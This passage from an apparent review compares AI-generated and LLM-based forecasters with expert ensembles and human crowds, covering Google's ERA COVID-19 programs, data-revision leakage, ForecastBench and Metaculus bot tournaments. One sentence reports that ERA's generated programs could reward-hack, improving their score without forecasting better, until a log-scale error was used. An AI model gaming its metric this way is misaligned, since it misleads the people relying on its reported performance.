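Rewarding teams for their contribution would also weaken their incentive to forecast honestly. In the three-model example, suppose the third team knows the truth is 0. If it submits 0, the average is −0.5 and the team's contribution is 0.313. If it submits +1.5 instead, the average is 0 and its contribution is 0.563. WIS does not have this problem, because it is a proper score. Real teams know less about their rivals, but hubs publish every forecast, so a team could easily notice that the others are usually too low when cases are rising.

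Publishing each model's contribution without awarding prizes for it would avoid most of this. In *modelimportance*, Kim, Shandross and colleagues (2026) describe free software that calculates both measures from forecasts in the standard hub format and lets the user choose how to treat missing forecasts. They counted 31 hubs as of March 2026. A developer with a new epidemic model could use the software to check whether adding the model's forecasts to a hub's stored forecasts improves the ensemble, though the result would be retrospective unless the developer had submitted the forecasts on time.

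## AI-written COVID-19 models against the CDC ensemble

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble is hard to beat because it combines forecasts from many expert teams. In 2025, Google researchers reported that AI-written forecasting programs clearly outperformed it. However, the hub's teams had used the early numbers available each week, while Google's programs used corrected numbers released later. The next winter, Google submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known, so it lost this advantage, and its entry still did very well.

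### How ERA writes a forecasting program

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system Google calls Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). The paper first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature* published it in May 2026. The user gives ERA a problem, data and a score to improve. A language model writes a program, ERA runs and scores it, and the language model rewrites it to get a better score.

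Always rewriting the latest program could lead to a dead end, so ERA keeps every program in a tree and chooses which one to rewrite next. Each program's priority is its rank among all the programs so far plus a bonus that shrinks each time ERA rewrites the program or one of its descendants. ERA therefore works on a promising program for a while, then returns to an older one that it has rarely rewritten.

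The programs forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories, for the current week and the three after it. The score was the mean WIS, the hub's own error measure. Each run produced 2,000 programs and kept the one with the lowest WIS on a set of validation weeks. The lowest of 2,000 scores is partly luck, so Aygün and colleagues tested the chosen programs on later weeks.

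### Two claims about the 2024/25 season

For the first claim, which covers the whole season, Aygün and colleagues ran 14 searches, one for every two weeks. They used six weeks of validation forecasts to choose a program from each search, then used that program to forecast the next few weeks. They joined the results into one entry called Google Retrospective. Its mean WIS was 25.9, an 11% improvement on the hub ensemble's 29.1.

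The second claim is that 14 generated models beat the hub ensemble. These are different from the 14 programs behind Google Retrospective. Aygün and colleagues gave ERA short public descriptions of eight hub models, and ERA wrote its own version of each. ERA then combined the ideas behind pairs of these models. Eight models make 28 pairs, but the paper reports 28 hybrids in one place and 26 in another. Two other Google AI tools, Deep Research and AI co-scientist, suggested further strategies. ERA therefore produced at least 34 candidates, each the best of 2,000 programs.

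The searches selected programs by their weighted interval score on forecasts dated February 22 to March 29, 2025. Aygün and colleagues then compared all the candidates with the hub ensemble on forecasts dated April 5, 12 and 19. The 14 that beat it were ten hybrids, two strategies from Deep Research, one from AI co-scientist, and one of the eight rewritten hub models. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), nine other generated models did worse than the hub's naive baseline.

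The 14 winners were therefore identified from the test results. A forecaster in early April would have had to choose one candidate without those results. The validation scores would have helped, because the best model on the test had ranked second in validation. It combined a model of how the epidemic spreads with one based on seasonal averages.

The test was also short. Each model made 624 forecasts, across three dates, four forecast weeks and 52 locations, but these cover only six different weeks of admissions. If the hub ensemble forecast poorly in April, many candidates would have beaten it at the same time. The ranking also depended on the period, since Google Retrospective beat the ensemble over the season but lost to it in these three weeks. Its developers told a referee that they had picked the weeks blindly and that the program happened to do poorly in them.

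### How revised data help a forecaster

Some hospitals report late or correct their reports afterward, so the first published count for a week can differ a lot from the final one. Hub teams have to forecast from the first count, but the hub scores everyone against the final one.

Suppose a state first reports 200 admissions for last week, and late reports raise the number to 260. Admissions are growing by 5% a week. A forecaster who adds 5% to the early number predicts 210 for this week. Another who uses the same method a few months later starts from 260 and predicts 273 for the same week. If the true number is 273, the first forecast is off by 63 and the second is exactly right.

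Google Retrospective was in the second position. Aygün and colleagues used the data as they stood on May 1, 2025 for the entire season, and acknowledged in their methods section that this ignored differences from the data available when each forecast would have been made. This is leakage, although the programs never saw the outcomes they had to predict, whereas time-series foundation models may have trained on the test series.

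Using final data also made it easier to give narrow ranges. Real forecasters must widen their ranges because the latest number may be revised. A program that has only seen final data can treat that number as exact. One referee remarked that the clearest advantage of ERA's programs was their narrower ranges, which still usually contained the true number. That could be a sign of skill, but using final data would also have narrowed the ranges. None of the referees mentioned data revisions.

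### The re-analysis by Bracher and Funk

Johannes Bracher, who led the 2021 paper on WIS, and the epidemiologist Sebastian Funk examined the result in August 2026. They concluded in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) that leakage explains nearly all of the gain.

Google Retrospective's gain over the hub ensemble was concentrated in time. For forecasts dated December 28, 2024, the mean WIS was 73 for the ensemble and 49 for Google Retrospective. That one week accounted for 28% of the total difference, and holiday weeks are especially prone to revisions. In the paper's plots for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly did not match the final data for the preceding weeks, which suggests that the ensemble's members had started from different data.

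ERA's developers shared their forecasts on request. For 1,430 state-weeks (one location on one forecast date each), Bracher and Funk checked how much the latest value available at the time was later revised. In the nine state-weeks with the largest absolute revisions, the mean WIS was 88 for Google Retrospective and 189 for the hub ensemble. These nine, fewer than 1% of the total, accounted for 20% of the overall difference between the two models.

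They next sorted all state-weeks into five groups by the size of the revision. In the table, a ratio below 1 means Google Retrospective did better than the hub ensemble.

| Later change in the latest number | Share of state-weeks | Google Retrospective's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
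| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Where the numbers barely changed, Google Retrospective and the CDC ensemble had started from the same information, and they scored the same. Where the numbers changed by more than a quarter, Google Retrospective was 31% better. The results were similar when grouped by the change in the number of admissions. The ratio was 1.01 where the latest count changed by at most one admission and 0.81 where it changed by more than 25.

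The case for leakage is strong, but it is harder to establish from this table that leakage explains "virtually the entire" gain. The rounded ratios imply that the group with the largest percentage revisions produced only about half of the total gain. The rest came from state-weeks with revisions of 1% to 25%, where the gain did not grow steadily with the size of the revision (8% in the second group, 5% in the third). Small revisions might not explain all of that gain. But the groups are based only on revisions to the latest number, and hospitals may have revised earlier weeks too, so some state-weeks with small revisions probably had more leakage than the table suggests.

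Grouping state-weeks by the absolute change in admissions is more favorable to Bracher and Funk's conclusion. By the same kind of calculation, about three quarters of the gain came from the 19% of state-weeks where the count changed by more than 25 admissions. The best test would be to rerun the 14 searches with the data as they stood on each forecast date and see how much of the 11% remains.

The dates in the *Peer Review File* suggest a second leak, which Bracher and Funk do not discuss. The first search chose its program using forecasts dated October 5 to November 9, 2024, and the test began with the forecast dated November 16. A forecast dated November 9 runs through the week ending November 30. If the search scored all four weeks of every validation forecast, a quarter of the validation scores depended on admissions that nobody could have known when the first test forecast was due, and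 the search would have favored programs that happened to suit the test weeks. Where revisions were tiny, Google Retrospective only matched the ensemble, so either this leak helped little or the programs would have been slightly worse than the ensemble without it.

Both leaks probably also affected the claim about 14 winning models, because the April test used the same final data. The first leak also affects the finding that six of ERA's eight versions of hub models beat the originals, because the original teams had worked in real time. That leak matters less for comparisons between generated models, such as Aygün and colleagues' report that 11 of 26 hybrids beat both of their parent models, because ERA's programs all had the same data.

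Bracher and Funk still call it impressive that a system could match the CDC ensemble. They stress that their criticism concerns the test, not the method, partly because Google had by then tested the method prospectively. They say they will link any reply from ERA's developers, but their manuscript does not link one.

### The 2025/26 season

In November 2025 Google began submitting weekly flu forecasts to the CDC's challenge. Late that year it also joined the COVID-19 hub and a new hub for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Like every other team, Google could use only the data available on the day of each forecast.

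In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report that an ensemble of ERA's models consistently matched or beat the hub ensembles for all three diseases. RSV was a harder test in one respect, because the models had little past data to learn from.

Reports of the exact ranking differ slightly. In April, Google Research (2026) wrote in *Four ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance* that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. RSV had no public leaderboard, so the RSV result came from internal analyses. In May, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) showed in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts ranked first for all three diseases, averaged over the season. Bracher and Funk also describe the entry as topping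 the leaderboards for all three.

These rankings used WIS computed on the logarithms of the admission counts, according to Google Research. The log scale penalizes forecasting 110 when the truth is 100 about as much as forecasting 1,100 when the truth is 1,000. The ordinary scale penalizes the second error ten times as much, so large states dominate the average. Martinson and colleagues found that having ERA optimize an error on the log scale prevented reward hacking, in which programs improve their score without forecasting better. Teams that had tuned their models to the ordinary scale may have been at a small disadvantage in these rankings. The margins can't be compared with the 11% reported for 2024/25, which was on the ordinary scale.

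Nicholas Reich, a co-author of the prospective study, studies hub ensembles, co-wrote the leave-one-model-out work described in the previous section, and runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards. Google Research discloses that Reich is a consultant on the project. This conflict of interest matters less than it would in a retrospective study, because the forecasts predate the outcomes and the CDC keeps them in a public repository, so outsiders can score them again. Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group does this for flu and includes Google's entries in its reports.

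### Why the two seasons' results are compatible

The two results can both be true. Bracher and Funk's results suggest that ERA was about as good as the hub ensemble in the first season, and a system that matches the ensemble one year can beat it the next. This could explain why ERA's gain largely disappeared under scrutiny in one season and seemed to come back in the next. The order of the models also changes a lot between seasons, as it did in FluSight.

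Google had also changed the method. In 2024/25, each search picked the single program that had done best on six recent weeks, and a new search replaced that program two weeks later. For 2025/26, the developers looked for code that would work across the whole season and combined several generated models. Choosing one program based on a short validation period is risky for the same reason that weights fitted on recent scores are erratic.

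Because the new entry was an ensemble, its result gives little information about any single generated model. Suppose five generated models each have a mean squared error 20% higher than the hub ensemble's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. By the formula from the first section, the error of their average is 1.2 × (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 0.82 times the hub ensemble's, or 18% lower, even though each model alone does worse than the hub ensemble.

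The 2025/26 test supports the claim that a language model can write models that are accurate and varied enough to make a strong ensemble. It does not confirm the earlier claim that 14 individual models beat the CDC ensemble. The ensemble finding may be more useful to a health department, which needs a good forecast regardless of how many programs produced it.

Google's flu submissions could also show how much the averaging added. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) lists two, FluEns and FluBoostQR, which appear from their names to be an ensemble and a single model based on boosted trees. If so, comparing their scores over the same weeks would also show how a single generated model does in real time.

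For flu, the FluSight ensemble that Google was compared against also contained Google's own forecasts. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists FluEns among the ensemble's models. One entry among dozens has only a small effect on a median, but if FluEns was better than the others, it probably improved the ensemble slightly. Google's lead over an ensemble of everyone else's models would then be a little larger than the leaderboard suggests. As with AutoGluon and TabPFN-3, scoring the ensemble with and without FluEns would show what Google's entry adds.

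### Testing on old data snapshots or on future data

Bracher and Funk recommend testing new models prospectively on the hubs. This prevents leakage through both data revisions and pretraining data, because the revised numbers don't exist yet. It also stops developers from choosing among models after the results are in, if they name their entry in advance.

Besides the long wait, the main drawback is that each season gives only one result. Results for three diseases in the same winter are not independent, since a holiday or a change in hospital reporting can affect all of them. A second strong season would therefore add more evidence than a closer look at the first. Developers also can't rerun a season to see which part of their system mattered. Martinson and colleagues used retrospective experiments to find this out, including the one on log-scale errors.

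Data snapshots, saved copies of a dataset as it stood on each date, can make retrospective tests much fairer. Bracher and Funk point to an existing repository of them and to new software, EpiBenchmark, that fetches and freezes them. Researchers who use snapshots should give the model old versions of the training data as well as the latest number, because the model can learn how large revisions usually are only by comparing early counts with final ones.

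Snapshots would have removed the largest known problem from the 2024/25 test with modest effort. The developers would still have had hindsight, because they designed the test after most of the season was over, and the language model's training data might still have included information about that winter.

Researchers can easily make the same mistake elsewhere. Bracher and Funk say that retrospective studies of hub data regularly fail to reconstruct what forecasters knew, and that many mention the use of final data only as a limitation. Statistics agencies also revise economic figures, so a model tested on today's version of past growth rates has the same advantage over forecasters who worked at the time. The advantage is easy to overlook when researchers compare a model with archived forecasts, because if they had rerun the baselines themselves, both sides would normally have used the same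 data.

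## Language models against crowds of human forecasters

Google's COVID-19 programs had to beat an ensemble of models built by expert teams. Researchers who test language models on news events, such as elections or product launches, compare them with ensembles of people instead. Many people estimate the probability that something will happen by a given date, and a website or a researcher combines their estimates into one. Whether an AI forecasts at "human level" depends on who those people are and how their estimates are combined.

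### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Like WIS, the Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance expects to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by reporting 80%, and 0.20 by claiming certainty. Even someone who knows the exact chances can't expect to score zero when outcomes are uncertain, so the same score can be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another.

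The Brier score is a squared error, so the ambiguity decomposition applies to it. A model that beats a typical person may therefore still lose to the average of several such people's forecasts.

### Which humans a model has to beat

A typical individual is the weakest common human baseline, because one person's errors are not averaged out. The median of a public survey is an ensemble of untrained people. The median of superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, is an ensemble of strong forecasters picked in advance. A prediction-market price is a weighted ensemble, because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade against it, and larger bets move it further.

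Whether a language model outperforms human forecasters can depend on the choice of human baseline. Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. The best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd but significantly worse scores than a group of experts.

The rule for merging forecasts also affects how strong a crowd baseline is. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one public survey, the mean answer to each question scored 0.159 and the median scored 0.145, so a researcher who used the mean would compare an AI with a baseline that had 9% more error. For superforecasters the choice made little difference (0.112 against 0.111). Not every crowd is a strong baseline. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a mean or median is often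 only modestly better than a randomly chosen member.

### The first systems to approach a crowd

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searches the news, asks two versions of GPT-4 for six forecasts in all, and averages them after trimming the extremes. They tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. The system forecast each question on up to five dates.

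The system scored 0.179 and the platforms' crowd forecasts scored 0.149, where lower is better. An average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight, a ratio chosen on validation data, scored 0.146. This was 2% less error than the crowd alone, even though the system's own error was 20% higher than the crowd's. A version of the system without news or fine-tuning scored 0.206, and combining it with the crowd forecasts gave 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone.

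Halawi and colleagues also reported a setting in which their system beat the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.240 against 0.247. This setting covers the 22% of forecasts that were made early in the period a question was open, with at least five relevant articles and a crowd forecast between 30% and 70%. They found these conditions on validation data, so they did not choose them to fit the test results. But the crowd was a weak baseline on those questions, since it scored hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

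In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 language models the same 31 forecasting questions three times each and took the median forecast for each question. These medians had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median forecasts in a Metaculus tournament with 925 participants.

With only 31 questions, the test could miss large differences. An equivalence test showed only that the gap was smaller than 0.081, which is about three times the gap between the public and superforecasters on ForecastBench, the benchmark described below. The study also doesn't show that averaging made the models competitive, because GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd. GPT-4 was picked as the best single model after the fact, though, so luck may have helped it. The models also shared a bias that averaging could not remove. Their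 mean forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues gave two models the human median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The average of each model's original forecast and the human median scored significantly better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

### ForecastBench and its human round

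*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that releases new questions every two weeks about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have trained on the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and others are made by applying templates to public datasets, for example, whether the number of protests in a country will rise by 10% within a month.

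For the human baselines, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered questions from a set of 200 in July 2024. Each question got about 49 answers from the public and about eight from superforecasters, who had nine days and could discuss their forecasts partway through. Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast.

| Forecaster, 2024 | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.096 |
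| Public median | 0.121 |
| Best language model, with the crowd's forecasts in its prompt | 0.122 |
| Best language model, without them | 0.136 |

In 2024, a language model could match the public median only if it was also given another human crowd's forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's update about a year later, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the public median had fallen from second place to 22nd. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and the superforecaster median scored 0.081.

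### How the AIA Forecaster averages its own runs

Bridgewater, an investment company, developed the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues describe in their 2025 report. It makes a forecast in four steps:

1. Ten copies of a language-model agent research the question separately. Each one decides what to search for, reads the results, and gives a probability.
2. The system averages the ten probabilities.
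3. A supervisor agent reads the ten explanations, looks for disagreements, and runs more searches to settle them. Its new forecast replaces the average only if it reports high confidence.
4. Platt scaling pushes the result away from 50%. It raises the odds to the power of 1.73, which turns 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%. Language models tend to hedge, and this corrects for it.

On ForecastBench questions from the human round, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. The formula from the first section implies an error correlation of about 0.96 between runs, so averaging even a thousand runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135. Much of this shared error comes from the unpredictability of the events.

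The supervisor lowered the score to 0.1125. Simpler ways of merging the forecasts with a language model did worse than the plain average. A model that picked the best of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191, and one that read them all and wrote its own forecast scored 0.1168, because it gave outliers too much weight.

The full AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and the superforecaster median 0.1110, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Karger and colleagues report a score of 0.096 for the same superforecasts because they gave the 76 market forecasts, as a group, the same weight as the 422 dataset forecasts, whereas Alur and colleagues pooled all 498. Weighting the two groups equally would shrink the AIA Forecaster's lead from 3% to about 1.5%.

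Without Platt scaling, the system would have been slightly behind the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues also applied this correction to the superforecaster median, trying a range of powers, and their system stayed ahead even with the power that gave the humans their best score. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a less careful study in which a language model scored 0.0934 after Platt scaling, beating a Metaculus crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). The model scored 0.0999 without scaling, and the crowd's forecasts were not scaled.

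On the 76 market questions, the system scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it. The superforecasters scored 0.074, the price itself 0.097 and the public median 0.104. The superforecasters also had the price, so 0.075 is the fairer score to compare with theirs. But 0.085 is a better guide to how the system would do on a question that nobody is betting on.

Alur and colleagues ran these tests after the events, so a search could turn up pages written or updated later. One search for a share price as of July 2024 returned the price from July 2025. They estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked information this way. Removing the forecasts that an automatic check had flagged barely changed the score, but when they reviewed 502 search records by hand, they found that the automatic check had missed 9 of the 25 real leaks.

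### Improving on the market price without beating it

Alur and colleagues built a harder test from 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with five forecast dates for each. The market price had clearly lower error than the AIA Forecaster, scoring 0.111 against 0.126. They then fitted a weighted average of the two, which put a weight of 0.33 on the AIA Forecaster and scored 0.106, better than the market alone.

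An AI beats the market if its average error is lower than that of the market price. An AI with a higher average error can still improve on the market if its forecasts contain information that the price does not already reflect, which is what an encompassing test checks. A weight of one third on the AI's forecast means that the best estimate lies a third of the way from the price to that forecast. For example, if the price implies a 70% probability and the AI forecasts 40%, the best estimate is 60%.

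The price was therefore the better single forecast, but combining the two forecasts was better still. The combination did not need careful fitting, since the published scores and weight imply that a simple average would have scored about 0.107.

The gain is only about 0.005, and leaks could account for some of it, because they would look exactly like information that the market lacked. When Alur and colleagues tried a different language model, leaks in 17% of its searches affected 57% of the questions, so a leak rate of 1.65% could affect several percent of questions. They checked the effect of leaks on ForecastBench but not on this set of markets.

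Another test used markets that were still open, so their outcomes could not have leaked. On the 64 that closed within days, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 and the market price 0.111, but that is too few markets to tell which forecasts better.

Vaticinus Research, a forecasting group, reached a less favorable conclusion in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, leading models added almost no information to a liquid market price, and the amount did not increase as the models grew. Superforecasters added far more. The two studies tested different systems, since the AIA Forecaster has its own news search and averages ten runs. Vaticinus also warns that the fitted weight is a noisy measure, and Alur and colleagues' 95% interval for it runs from 0.12 to 0.47.

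### ForecastBench in 2026 and the copying problem

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The strongest was from Cassi AI (p = 0.41), and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, so this comparison is between two ensembles. In early July, the superforecaster median was still first overall, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

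The Brier Index is a scale on which, according to Epoch AI, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. It equals 100 × (1 − √score), where the score is adjusted for question difficulty. For market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's and adds back a constant. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on questions where the market scored 0.100, a lead of 0.017. With August's constant of 0.077, their adjusted score was 0.060, which gives an index of 75.6. Cassi's system had 76.6.

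The adjustment is necessary because the superforecasters last submitted forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the newer systems answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving systems with "a snapshot, not a live competitor". Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new human round for fall 2026. The constant also changes over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August although none of their forecasts had changed, so only gaps measured on the same date are meaningful.

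Forecasters on the main leaderboard can see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and can submit it as their own forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that doing this would earn an index of 70.9 on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than that price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for 527 tests.

The superforecaster median (p = 0.017) and Cassi's system (p = 0.004) came closest. Dominus, a pseudonymous writer who published the code, argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the reference since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because of its place on the same leaderboard.

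The benchmark's organizers run their own models with and without access to the market price. Access raised the typical index from 51.5, about as good as always answering 50%, to 68.1, but the models would still have done better by copying the price exactly. Some anonymous entries made forecasts very close to market prices. One had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price, although this doesn't prove that it copied.

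Using a public market price is legitimate, and the humans did it too. But a high score may then mostly reflect the traders' skill, and it is weak evidence of how well an entry would forecast questions without a market. Comparing each entry with the price available to it, as Dominus proposes, separates the entry's skill from the traders'. A tournament can also avoid the problem by hiding the human forecasts.

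### Averaged systems against single people

A comparison can also be unfair to the humans. Many AI systems average several runs or several models, so when they compete with individuals, only the AI systems benefit from averaging. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots. The result shows that a bot can beat nearly all the individuals in an open contest, but not that it would beat the median of their forecasts.

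One reader raised the reverse complaint about the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update, which compared single language models with the median of a group of superforecasters. The reader wanted one model compared with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. This is a good way to test whether models or people reason better about the future, but cost may matter more to someone who needs a forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. For the same money, a user can average many AI runs but perhaps not hire even one person.

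Metaculus runs tournaments that compare a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros. The Pros answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the choice. It merges each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. In the table, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The figures come from *FutureEval Spring Results* and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1.

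| Season | Bot team's score against the Pro team | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significantly different from zero (p = 0.935) |

The bot team has caught up with the Pro team. These results fit Alexander's summary that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, if "equal" refers to teams and "beat" refers to most individuals. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems.

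The Pros look stronger when forecasters are ranked individually. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in the summer four did. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) treats the team comparison as more rigorous because luck affects a ranking of many individuals more. The teams were nearly level in the spring although the Pros were individually stronger, so averaging probably helped the bots more than the Pros. The best bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and the team of ten bots scored −1.25.

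Larger bot teams did worse. In the summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. In the spring, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots did about equally well and that performance then declined as weaker bots joined. Using the median of every available bot to represent AI would therefore have greatly understated what AI can do. Among human forecasters on Metaculus, however, the ensemble of everyone consistently beat ensembles of only the best 5 to 30, according to an analysis that Halawi and colleagues cite.

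These scores don't show whether the bots' forecasts contain information that the Pros' forecasts lack. Metaculus has both teams' forecasts for the shared questions, so it could test this by averaging the two medians and comparing the average's score with the score of the Pros' median alone.
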